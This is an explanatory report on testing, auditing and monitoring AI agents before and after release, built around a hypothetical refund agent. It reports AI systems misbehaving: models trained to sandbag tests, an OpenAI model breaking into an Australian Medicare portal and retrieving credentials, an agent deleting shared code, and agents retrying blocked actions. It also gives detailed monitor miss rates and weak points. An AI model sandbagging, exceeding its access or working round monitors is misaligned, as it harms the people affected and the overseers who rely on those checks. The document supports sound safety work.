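*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models as decoys. The decoys could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, that didn't affect their scores. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

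The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, mainly because it relied too much on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Its deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues found them significantly more effective than the black-box methods. But the harmless decoys' odd behavior also set off the probes, and the team struggled to decide how far to trust them.

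In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought out the hidden ability in both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer that only wants to measure a model's real abilities can use this method without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to bring out than those a model conceals for its own reasons. They also say that ten models and one blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee.

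#### A larger comparison of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour after each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

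With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many different pieces of text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the activations helped much less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had a milder form of training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, reduced success across all models to 22.3%.

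Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help the investigator, which might use the tool too little, mistake noise for evidence, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Better investigators might therefore learn more from the same tools. The comparison also favours questioning, because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, while a hidden tendency to pay a thief in response to a secret phrase would not.

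An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, was one of the two strongest tools for reading or changing activations. In a different comparison, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that an oracle matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks in which a model was keeping a secret. The oracle also beat earlier methods of reading activations on all three tasks, though on one it improved the result only from 52% to 59%.

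These games are positive controls for inspection, but they don't provide the estimates of sensitivity and specificity that a release decision needs. In AuditBench, the investigator must always make ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a clean model. Even with no false alarms, a scan that finds 58% of faulty models would lower the earlier bound on the expected error only from about 45,000 to about 19,000 serious harmful actions a day. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary a lot with how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that nobody knows whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

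### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A tester who can see the activations may also be able to estimate how often a model will produce an output that has never appeared in a test. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small models with one, two or four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few to expect even one example of the output.

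One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a mix in which those that produce the rare output are more common. It corrects for the change by counting each input x that produces the output as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the probability of x in the original mix and q(x) is its probability in the new one.

Suppose one wording makes the refund agent pay a thief, and that wording appears in one in a million requests. The tester samples from a mix where it appears in one in ten, which is 100,000 times as often, so each success counts as 1/100,000. In 1,000 draws the tester would see about 100 successes, with a total weight of about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

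To build that mix, however, the tester has to find inputs that work, which can be impossible even when estimation is easy. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse, so no one can find an input that produces a particular code. But since the codes behave like random numbers, anyone can work out how often each should appear.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input. In its main version, the tester records the activations just before the model chooses its output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so n records give n² combinations. Suppose the refund agent pays a thief only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one request in 1,000. The operator's 10,000 tests would contain about ten of each, probably never together.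 Recombining them gives 100 million combinations, about 100 of which would lead to a payment, a rate of one in a million.

This could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. About 19,000 tests would give 365 million combinations, enough to expect one harmful combination at the operator's target rate, whereas the rule of three requires 1.1 billion tests. But the estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The method also can't include activity that no test has produced. If part of the network activates only in response to a secret phrase that no test contains, none of the 365 million combinations will include that activity.

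In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than running random inputs. However, before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

#### Newer methods

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and estimated their probability as zero, which is no more informative than a clean test record. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

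Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations and keeps those closest to producing the unwanted output. It then copies the survivors, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process until some produce that output. If one in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The changes follow a statistical model of normal activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that model.

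Which method is best depends on which mistakes matter more. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with this formula:

penalty = (true probability / estimate) − ln(true probability / estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. With penalties like these, activation extrapolation beat Parulekar and Liu's own method because it rarely underestimated, but their method was usually better when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. The refund operator should prefer estimates that are too high, since an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous agent. But a method's tendency to overestimate in small models doesn't guarantee an upper limit for a large one.

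All these experiments used models with at most four layers, artificial inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and outputs of a single token, but the operator is concerned about whole conversations and sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method that needs no samples, but it works on networks with random weights rather than trained language models.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to full answers from larger models, one request at a time. It makes a less safe version of the model by altering its activations, samples answers from that version, and reweights them according to how likely the original model was to give them. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.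 With this method, testers could measure the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues use in their forecasts with far fewer samples, but they would still have to choose the right request.

Estimates of rare outputs also depend on the mix of inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a mix broad enough to give at least a small probability to any input the model could receive in use. If the operator could show that no request is more than a million times as common in use as in this mix, the deployment risk would be at most a million times the estimated risk. To meet its target, the operator would then have to show that the estimated risk was below 2.7 in a million billion, far lower than any probability these experiments covered.

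### Giving outside auditors access

All of this requires access that developers rarely give outsiders, because anyone who copies the weights can use the model without its safeguards or sell it to a competitor. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access, starting with black-box. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Full white-box access also lets them copy the weights. De facto white-box access is enough for an auditor to train probes and estimate rare outputs.

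Tlaie and Farrell prefer audits at the developer's premises, where the weights never leave the building. They expect governments to resist visits by foreign auditors, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and countries would fear espionage. Until an international agreement exists, they recommend voluntary visits with deeper access. But being on site doesn't guarantee that access, as the outside researchers at OpenAI's offices found after the Hugging Face breach.

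Remote audits are easier to arrange but give thieves more opportunities. An auditor might fall for a phishing email, leave a password in a public file, or work for a hostile government. Tlaie and Farrell think the most promising technical protection is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When they wrote in March 2025, nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, was much further from being practical for large language models.

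They also recommend limiting how quickly data can leave the system. Suppose the refund agent has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than five months to copy the weights.

The same limit would also slow an honest auditor who wanted to copy the activations out of the protected system. If each token produces 8,192 two-byte numbers at one layer, then 10,000 requests of 500 tokens produce about 82 gigabytes, which would take three months to transfer. The auditor should therefore run the probe inside the system and take out only the results, since a yes or no for each of the 10,000 requests fits in less than two kilobytes.

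The developer and the auditor also need protection from each other. The developer could give the auditor a safer model than the one it plans to release, so the auditor should compare the tested model's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the released version. The auditor should also keep its test requests secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. Contracts can add confidentiality rules, penalties for leaks and limits on conflicts of interest. Tlaie and Farrell warn that such contracts must not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

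If the operator updates the refund agent every month, the auditor will need access every month too. It will also have to remeasure the accuracy of its probes, because further training changes the activations they read.

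## Monitoring after release

Tests and audits end before customers use the refund agent. After release, the operator can observe what customers send and how the agent responds. These requests come from the deployment distribution, and the agent receives a hundred times as many each day as the operator used in its tests. If fraudsters find a wording that no tester thought of, it will appear in this traffic.

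The drawback of monitoring after release is that the failures happen in actual use, so the operator needs to learn from as few of them as possible. How few depends on how many it detects and how quickly it responds.

### Detection and false alarms

Suppose the agent takes one serious harmful action in every million requests, or about one a day, which is 365 times the operator's target. A monitor checks every action and flags 90% of the harmful ones. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine.

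If staff check every alert and recognise the genuine ones, the expected number of harmful actions, up to and including the first one they find, is:

1 / sensitivity = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

If staff can review only 100 alerts a day and pick them at random, their chance of finding any one harmful action is about 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The expected number of harmful actions up to and including the first one they find then rises to 1 / 0.09, or about 11.

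A period in which staff find no harm also gives an upper limit on the harm rate. The rule of three still works, but the operator has to allow for the harmful actions it would have missed:

harm rate ≤ 3 / (number of requests × chance of finding each harmful action)

| Alerts checked a day | Chance of finding each harmful action | Expected harmful actions up to the first one found | Upper limit after 30 days with none found |
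|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 in ten million |
| 500 | 45% | 2.2 | 2.2 in ten million |
| 100 | 9% | 11 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.9% | 111 | 1.1 in 100,000 |

If the operator checks every alert, the limit after 30 days is about 2,700 times lower than the 3 in 10,000 from its tests. That limit still allows for about 40 serious harmful actions a year. Lowering it to one a year would take about 1,200 days without a detection. The limit also applies only to the period the operator has observed, so it doesn't account for a fraudster who may start using the system later.

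All these figures depend on knowing the monitor's sensitivity. If it catches 90% of most kinds of fraud but only 9% of one kind, the limit for that kind is ten times higher.

Computer-security teams have had the same trouble with false alarms for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the "base-rate fallacy", the mistake of trusting an accurate detector's alerts when the thing it detects is very rare. Teams can add exceptions to silence the most common false alarms, but each exception also silences the alarm for any thief whose request fits it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* studies how these exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there.

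Another remedy is to have an AI model sort the alerts before staff see them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on simulated cyberattacks. In the best arrangement, Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 a day to 3.3 without discarding any attack that the earlier stages had found. If the refund operator could do as well, staff checking 100 alerts a day would find the first harmful action after about 2.8 instead of 11. But in several other arrangements, the models also discarded real attacks, and the share of attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%.

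### Results from live traffic

Anthropic has published figures for monitors that it ran on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes models that check a chatbot's conversations and block help with making weapons, such as chemical or biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A linear probe scores every exchange using activations the chatbot has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The system passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. Anthropic ran the system for a month in shadow mode, recording what it would have refused.

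Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks actions, which is closer to what the refund operator needs. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In auto mode, a classifier checks its riskier actions before they take effect. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

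| Monitor | Live traffic | Blocked | Harmful cases missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 5,000 conversations | 0.38% more refusals | No live figure | 23.7% more computing |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% of queries | No live figure | 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases | A few extra tokens per action |

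A refusal rate of 0.05% would be 500 refusals a day at the refund agent's volume, which a small team could probably review. But the chatbot figures don't include a catch rate for real users, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifiers missed. Cunningham and colleagues instead report a red-teaming exercise of about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Only one attack drew harmful detail on more than five of the eight target questions, and none worked on all eight. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but the operator can't use it as the sensitivity in the formula.

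Auto mode's figures show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the refund agent took one action per request, the slower stage would reduce wrongly blocked actions from 85,000 to 4,000 a day. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

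Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

Other tasks may be much harder. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on four routine server-maintenance jobs, with instructions that varied in how specific and how risky they were. Auto mode let through 81% of the harmful actions. Some never reached the classifier because Claude Code's other rules had already allowed them, but the classifier still missed 70% of those it checked. This account is second-hand, and the researchers relied on another AI model, with some human checks, to decide which actions were harmful. The result is still a strong reason not to rely on a sensitivity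 figure measured for somebody else's monitor.

An agent may also get several chances. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to do the job, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. If the refund operator can't reverse a payment, it should involve a person after the first block.

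### Logs and planted cases

For every request, the operator should log:

- the customer's message and the agent's reply
- each tool call, including the amount and the account
- what the payment service did
- the versions of the agent and the monitor
- the monitor's score and any decision by staff.

The log should include facts learned later, for example that a returned parcel was empty. The agent must not be able to change the log.

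The operator can measure sensitivity by planting cases. Reading a random sample of the requests that the monitor passed is impractical, because in the example the monitor misses one harmful action in every ten million requests, and staff would have to read about ten million to find one. To plant cases, the operator writes fraudulent requests, mixes them into the live traffic and connects them to a simulated payment system, without telling staff which ones they are. If staff find 270 of 300 planted cases, the sensitivity is about 90%, with a plausible range of 86% to 93%. At 86%, the limit after 30 days without a detection is 1.2 in ten million instead of 1.1.

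Planted cases have to test the staff as well as the software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands.

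These testers weren't protecting their own systems, so the refund operator's staff may be more careful. But if staff recognised only 13.6% of the genuine alerts they saw, then on average the first harmful action they recognised would be about the eighth, even if they looked at every alert.

Planted cases cover only the kinds of fraud that the operator can imitate, so the operator should keep adding new kinds from its own incidents and other companies' reports. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and uses it as the basis for its examples of what auto mode should block. In one entry, an agent deleted shared copies of code because it had misread an instruction.

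### Delay in the Medicare portal case

A monitor that takes weeks to detect harm allows much more of it than one that takes minutes. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

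| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

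Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, which accounts for its extra day.

OpenAI found the breach only because it went back over billions of training and evaluation runs after the July attack on Hugging Face. It then took 29 days to tell the agency. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

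OpenAI was training and evaluating this experimental model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products, so this wasn't a failure of monitoring after release. But it shows how much harm can build up during such a delay. Over 54 days, the refund agent would take 54 serious harmful actions if it took one a day, and a trick that worked for fraudsters 1,000 times a day would work 54,000 times.

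A real-time monitor might have detected a warning sign, because the model tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it broke into the Medicare portal. A rule that referred repeated failures of this kind to a person, like auto mode's rule on blocked actions, might have stopped the model before the break-in.

Working out what happened from logs also takes time. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's later public statement, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. In that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better. The refund operator should decide before release whom it will tell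 about an incident and how soon, and it should give a first warning without waiting for a complete account.

### Checking the evidence every day

The operator will want to check the results every day and stop as soon as they look bad. Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for such repeated checks. If the operator ran a separate test on each day's data with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 79% (1 − 0.95^30).

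Sequential tests solve this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. It compares two harm rates and updates the likelihood ratio as results come in. Suppose the operator considers one harmful action per million requests worrying and one per ten million acceptable, for harms it can repair. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would find 0.9 a day on average at the worrying rate and 0.09 at the acceptable one. After t days, with k harmful actions found, the ratio is:

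likelihood ratio = 10^k × e^(−0.81t)

The operator stops the release if the ratio reaches 20 and expands it if the ratio falls to 1/20. If the true rate is acceptable, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. If the true rate is the worrying one, the chance that the operator wrongly expands the release is also at most 1 in 20. The ratio would fall to 1/20 after 3.7 days if staff found no harmful actions, and it would pass 20 if they found two in the first 47 hours.

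The test assumes that the harm rate doesn't change, but it will if fraudsters learn a new trick. After 30 days without a detection, the ratio would be so low that staff would have to find at least 12 harmful actions to raise it to 20. The operator can avoid this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Two detections within 47 hours would then always be enough to stop the agent. With this reset, however, the 1 in 20 limit no longer holds, and an acceptable agent will eventually set off a false alarm.

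For harms that the operator can't repair, it should stop the agent after the first detected case, without using a ratio. An agent that met its target of one serious harmful action a year would have only about a 7% chance of having one detected in its first 30 days at full traffic.

### Staged release, stopping rules and rollback

A staged release starts with a small share of the traffic and expands as long as monitoring finds no harmful actions. The same formula gives a limit on how fast to expand. After n requests with no harmful action found, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3 / (0.9n). The expected number of harmful actions in the next stage is then at most 3.3 if that stage handles another n requests, and at most 33 if it handles 10n. This limit depends only on the ratio of requests in the next stage to all requests before it.

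An operator that began with 1,000 requests and doubled the running total every day would reach a million requests a day on the twelfth day. To keep the limit for each stage at one harmful action instead of 3.3, it could increase the total by only 30% a day, so it would need 33 days to reach the same daily volume.

The operator should choose the requests for each stage at random, because volunteers may behave differently from other customers. Even a random sample can't include people who haven't heard about the agent yet. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test (a trial with early users) can partly correct for differences between test and deployment requests, but not for changes over time.

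Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as an optional research preview on one subscription plan. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for individuals and small teams but still let large companies choose whether to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

The operator should write its stopping rules before the first stage, when it has no results to explain away. For the refund agent, they might be:

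1. Stop all payments on the first confirmed serious harmful action.
2. Stop expanding if staff find fewer than 85% of the planted cases in any week.
3. Hold payments if the log or the monitor stops working.
4. Go back one stage if the queue of unchecked alerts grows for three days in a row.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or an earlier way of working. Its speed matters as much as the monitor's. If fraudsters use a trick 1,000 times a day, a shutdown that takes eight hours because a manager has to approve it will let through about 330 payments. An automatic shutdown that takes a minute will usually let through one or none. The earlier version of the agent may have the same fault, especially if both versions came from the same purchased model, so the operator also needs enough staff to handle urgent refunds without an agent and should practise the switch before release.

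### Testing again after updates

A clean month of monitoring is evidence about the version that was running. If the operator updates the agent every month, no version ever handles more than about 30 million requests, so the upper limit for any one version never gets below 1.1 in ten million. The operator can count earlier months only if it has reason to think the update did not change how the agent handles dangerous requests. Updating less often would give the operator stronger evidence about each version.

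Before a new version handles real payments, the operator should add the planted cases and every harmful request in its log to the usual retest. It should also judge the new version against the limits it recorded for the old one. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a scheme in which a second test with the same failure limit and range of inputs either confirms the original certificate or defeats it. An operator that could relax the limit after a bad result would lose this check.

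Changes to the monitor need testing too. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, supplied attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

### Where monitoring fails

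To prevent irreversible losses, the operator can hold every flagged payment until somebody has checked it, but payments the monitor misses will still go through. At one attempted theft a day and a sensitivity of 90%, about 36 thefts a year would succeed. To cut that to one, the monitor would need a sensitivity of about 99.7%. Holding payments also makes honest customers wait. If staff can check only 100 of 1,000 alerts a day, the queue grows by 900 payments every day.

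Some harm leaves no sign in the logs. A thief who falsely claims that a parcel arrived broken may write exactly what an honest customer would. A chatbot's answer may look harmless until the user combines it with something from another source. In these cases the monitor's sensitivity is close to zero, and a clean record puts no useful limit on the risk. Outside evidence, such as inspections of returned goods, can help, but it often arrives weeks later.

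Privacy rules limit what a company may read. When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without auto mode, it looked only at flagged sessions from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. If a typical 30% of the refund agent's customers agreed, the operator would find only 27% of harmful actions instead of 90%, and its limit after 30 days would rise to about 3.7 in ten million. Those who agreed would not be typical, though, because fraudsters would have good reason to refuse. An automatic monitor that covers all customers but lets staff read only the messages it flags would lose less evidence and still protect most people's privacy.

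Developers also monitor reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but this monitoring has become less reliable.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it receives no logs from other people's copies and can't stop those copies from taking harmful actions or restore them to an earlier version. It can still monitor the service it runs itself, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to use that service. If a developer's case for release depends on monitoring, that case therefore can't justify publishing the weights.

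## Combining safeguards into one argument for release

The refund agent's operator may have several safeguards, such as a payment limit, a scan with a probe and two monitors. Each can fail, and the operator can multiply their failure rates only if the failures are independent. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of thefts. Together they miss 0.01% only if the second monitor also misses just 1% of the thefts that the first one missed. Those thefts are probably harder to spot, so the combined miss rate is probably higher.

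Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that check the same input. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares they miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same inputs. Then:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors each miss 1% of attempts and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, the first term is 0.01% and the second is about 0.1%. About 0.11% of attempts then get past both, eleven times the rate found by multiplying the two miss rates. If thieves made 1,000 attempts a day, about 400 a year would get past both instead of about 37.

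The error grows as failures get rarer, because the first term shrinks much faster than the second. If two safeguards failed independently, each on 1 in 19,100 requests, together they would meet the operator's target of one serious harmful action a year. With a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, the operator should expect about 1,900 a year.

Two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one fails, so an operator that doesn't know how correlated their failures are can still claim that their joint miss rate is at most the lower of their individual rates. For the two monitors that is 1%, the same as for the better monitor alone. The second monitor may still be worth having, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extremely high safety usually needs several protections because no single technique is dependable enough. But the operator needs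 evidence before it can claim a joint miss rate below 1%.

### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence on shared failures comes from an experiment that Knight and Leveson described in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately and without discussing the task, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial on a million inputs.

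The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, according to Knight and Leveson's formula. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked a case when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

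The experiment covered only one problem, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also rejected assuming independence, because they found the arguments for it too weak.

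In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and got a similar result. They gave the original specification to coding agents that used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference, and many programs contained the same mistake about the smallest circle enclosing three points.

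A majority vote among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three failed 419 times. Voting works well when only one program makes a mistake, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share.

### Measurements on AI safeguards

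Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same effect in safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a safeguard should block. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%. Yang also paired one of the judges with 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

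This is a good reason to combine different types of safeguard, but it doesn't prove that rules and judges fail independently. The 1.3% comes from only seven actions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence. No attacker was trying to get past both safeguards. Independent safeguards can also be ineffective. In one collection, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions, and most of those misses involved cloud systems that the rules didn't cover.

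Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' miss rate by a fifth. The miss rate of a stack that also contained three judges did not change, because the judges already caught the additional actions that the new rules caught. An operator can therefore spend money to improve a safeguard's score without making the release safer.

The miss rate also depends on how an operator counts referrals. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if reviewers stop all 47, which is doubtful given the 13.6% rejection rate among Anthropic's paid testers.

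Buying judges from different companies may help less than the operator expects. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and found that changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. These panels graded text rather than monitoring an agent, so the numbers may not apply to monitors.

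An attacker makes the problem harder because they can look for weaknesses the safeguards share. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks against seven safeguards, separately and together. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the combined safeguards let more attacks through than the separate measurements predicted. They used two old, small language models, so the gap may differ in size for current systems. The operator should still plant its test cases in the complete system, with every safeguard on, and count how many get through.

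### Adding tests to a design argument

Besides its safeguards, an operator may have reasons to trust the agent's design or training, and it needs to know how much those reasons add to a clean test record. Such reasons added a great deal in bridge building. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers came to understand the theory better, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% a decade.

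Suppose the operator trained the agent itself, on data it had checked, and is 90% confident before any testing that the agent has no fault that could cause serious harm. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine that confidence with the test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete set of starting beliefs, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that in the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result for the most pessimistic complete set that fits those beliefs.

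Here the operator has said nothing about the other 10%. Suppose that, if there is a fault, the agent does serious harm on a share x of requests. After m clean tests, the chance of serious harm on the next request is:

chance of failure = 0.1 × x(1 − x)^m / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^m]

The operator doesn't know x, so it uses the value that gives the highest chance of failure. If x were 1 in 100, the agent would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 10,000 tests. If x were one in a billion, the agent would pass the tests but do very little harm. The worst value is about 1 in 9,600, which gives a 3.9 in a million chance of failure.

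The tests alone give a much higher chance of failure. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next request at 1 / (m + 2), or about 1 in 10,000. For the refund agent, that is about 100 serious harmful actions a day, compared with at most four when the operator adds its 90% confidence. To reach its target, the operator would need about 14 million clean tests with that confidence and 365 million without it.

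But everything depends on the 90%. In this table, the agent has passed the same 10,000 tests in every row.

| Confidence beforehand that the fault is absent | Highest chance of failure on the next request | Serious harmful actions to expect, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 50% | 28 in a million | 28 a day |
| 90% | 3.9 in a million | 3.9 a day |
| 99% | 0.37 in a million | 135 a year |
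| 99.9% | 37 in a billion | 13 a year |
| 99.99% | 3.7 in a billion | 1.3 a year |

The tests can't supply this confidence. An agent that fails once in a billion requests would pass 10,000 tests almost every time, so an operator that was 90% sure its agent had no such fault would still be only 90% sure after testing. Its confidence has to come from a proof, from training records, or from how often similar arguments have turned out to be right. To meet its target with the tests it has, the operator would have to be about 99.993% sure. That means at most one in about 13,000 equally good arguments could be wrong, which would be very hard to defend.

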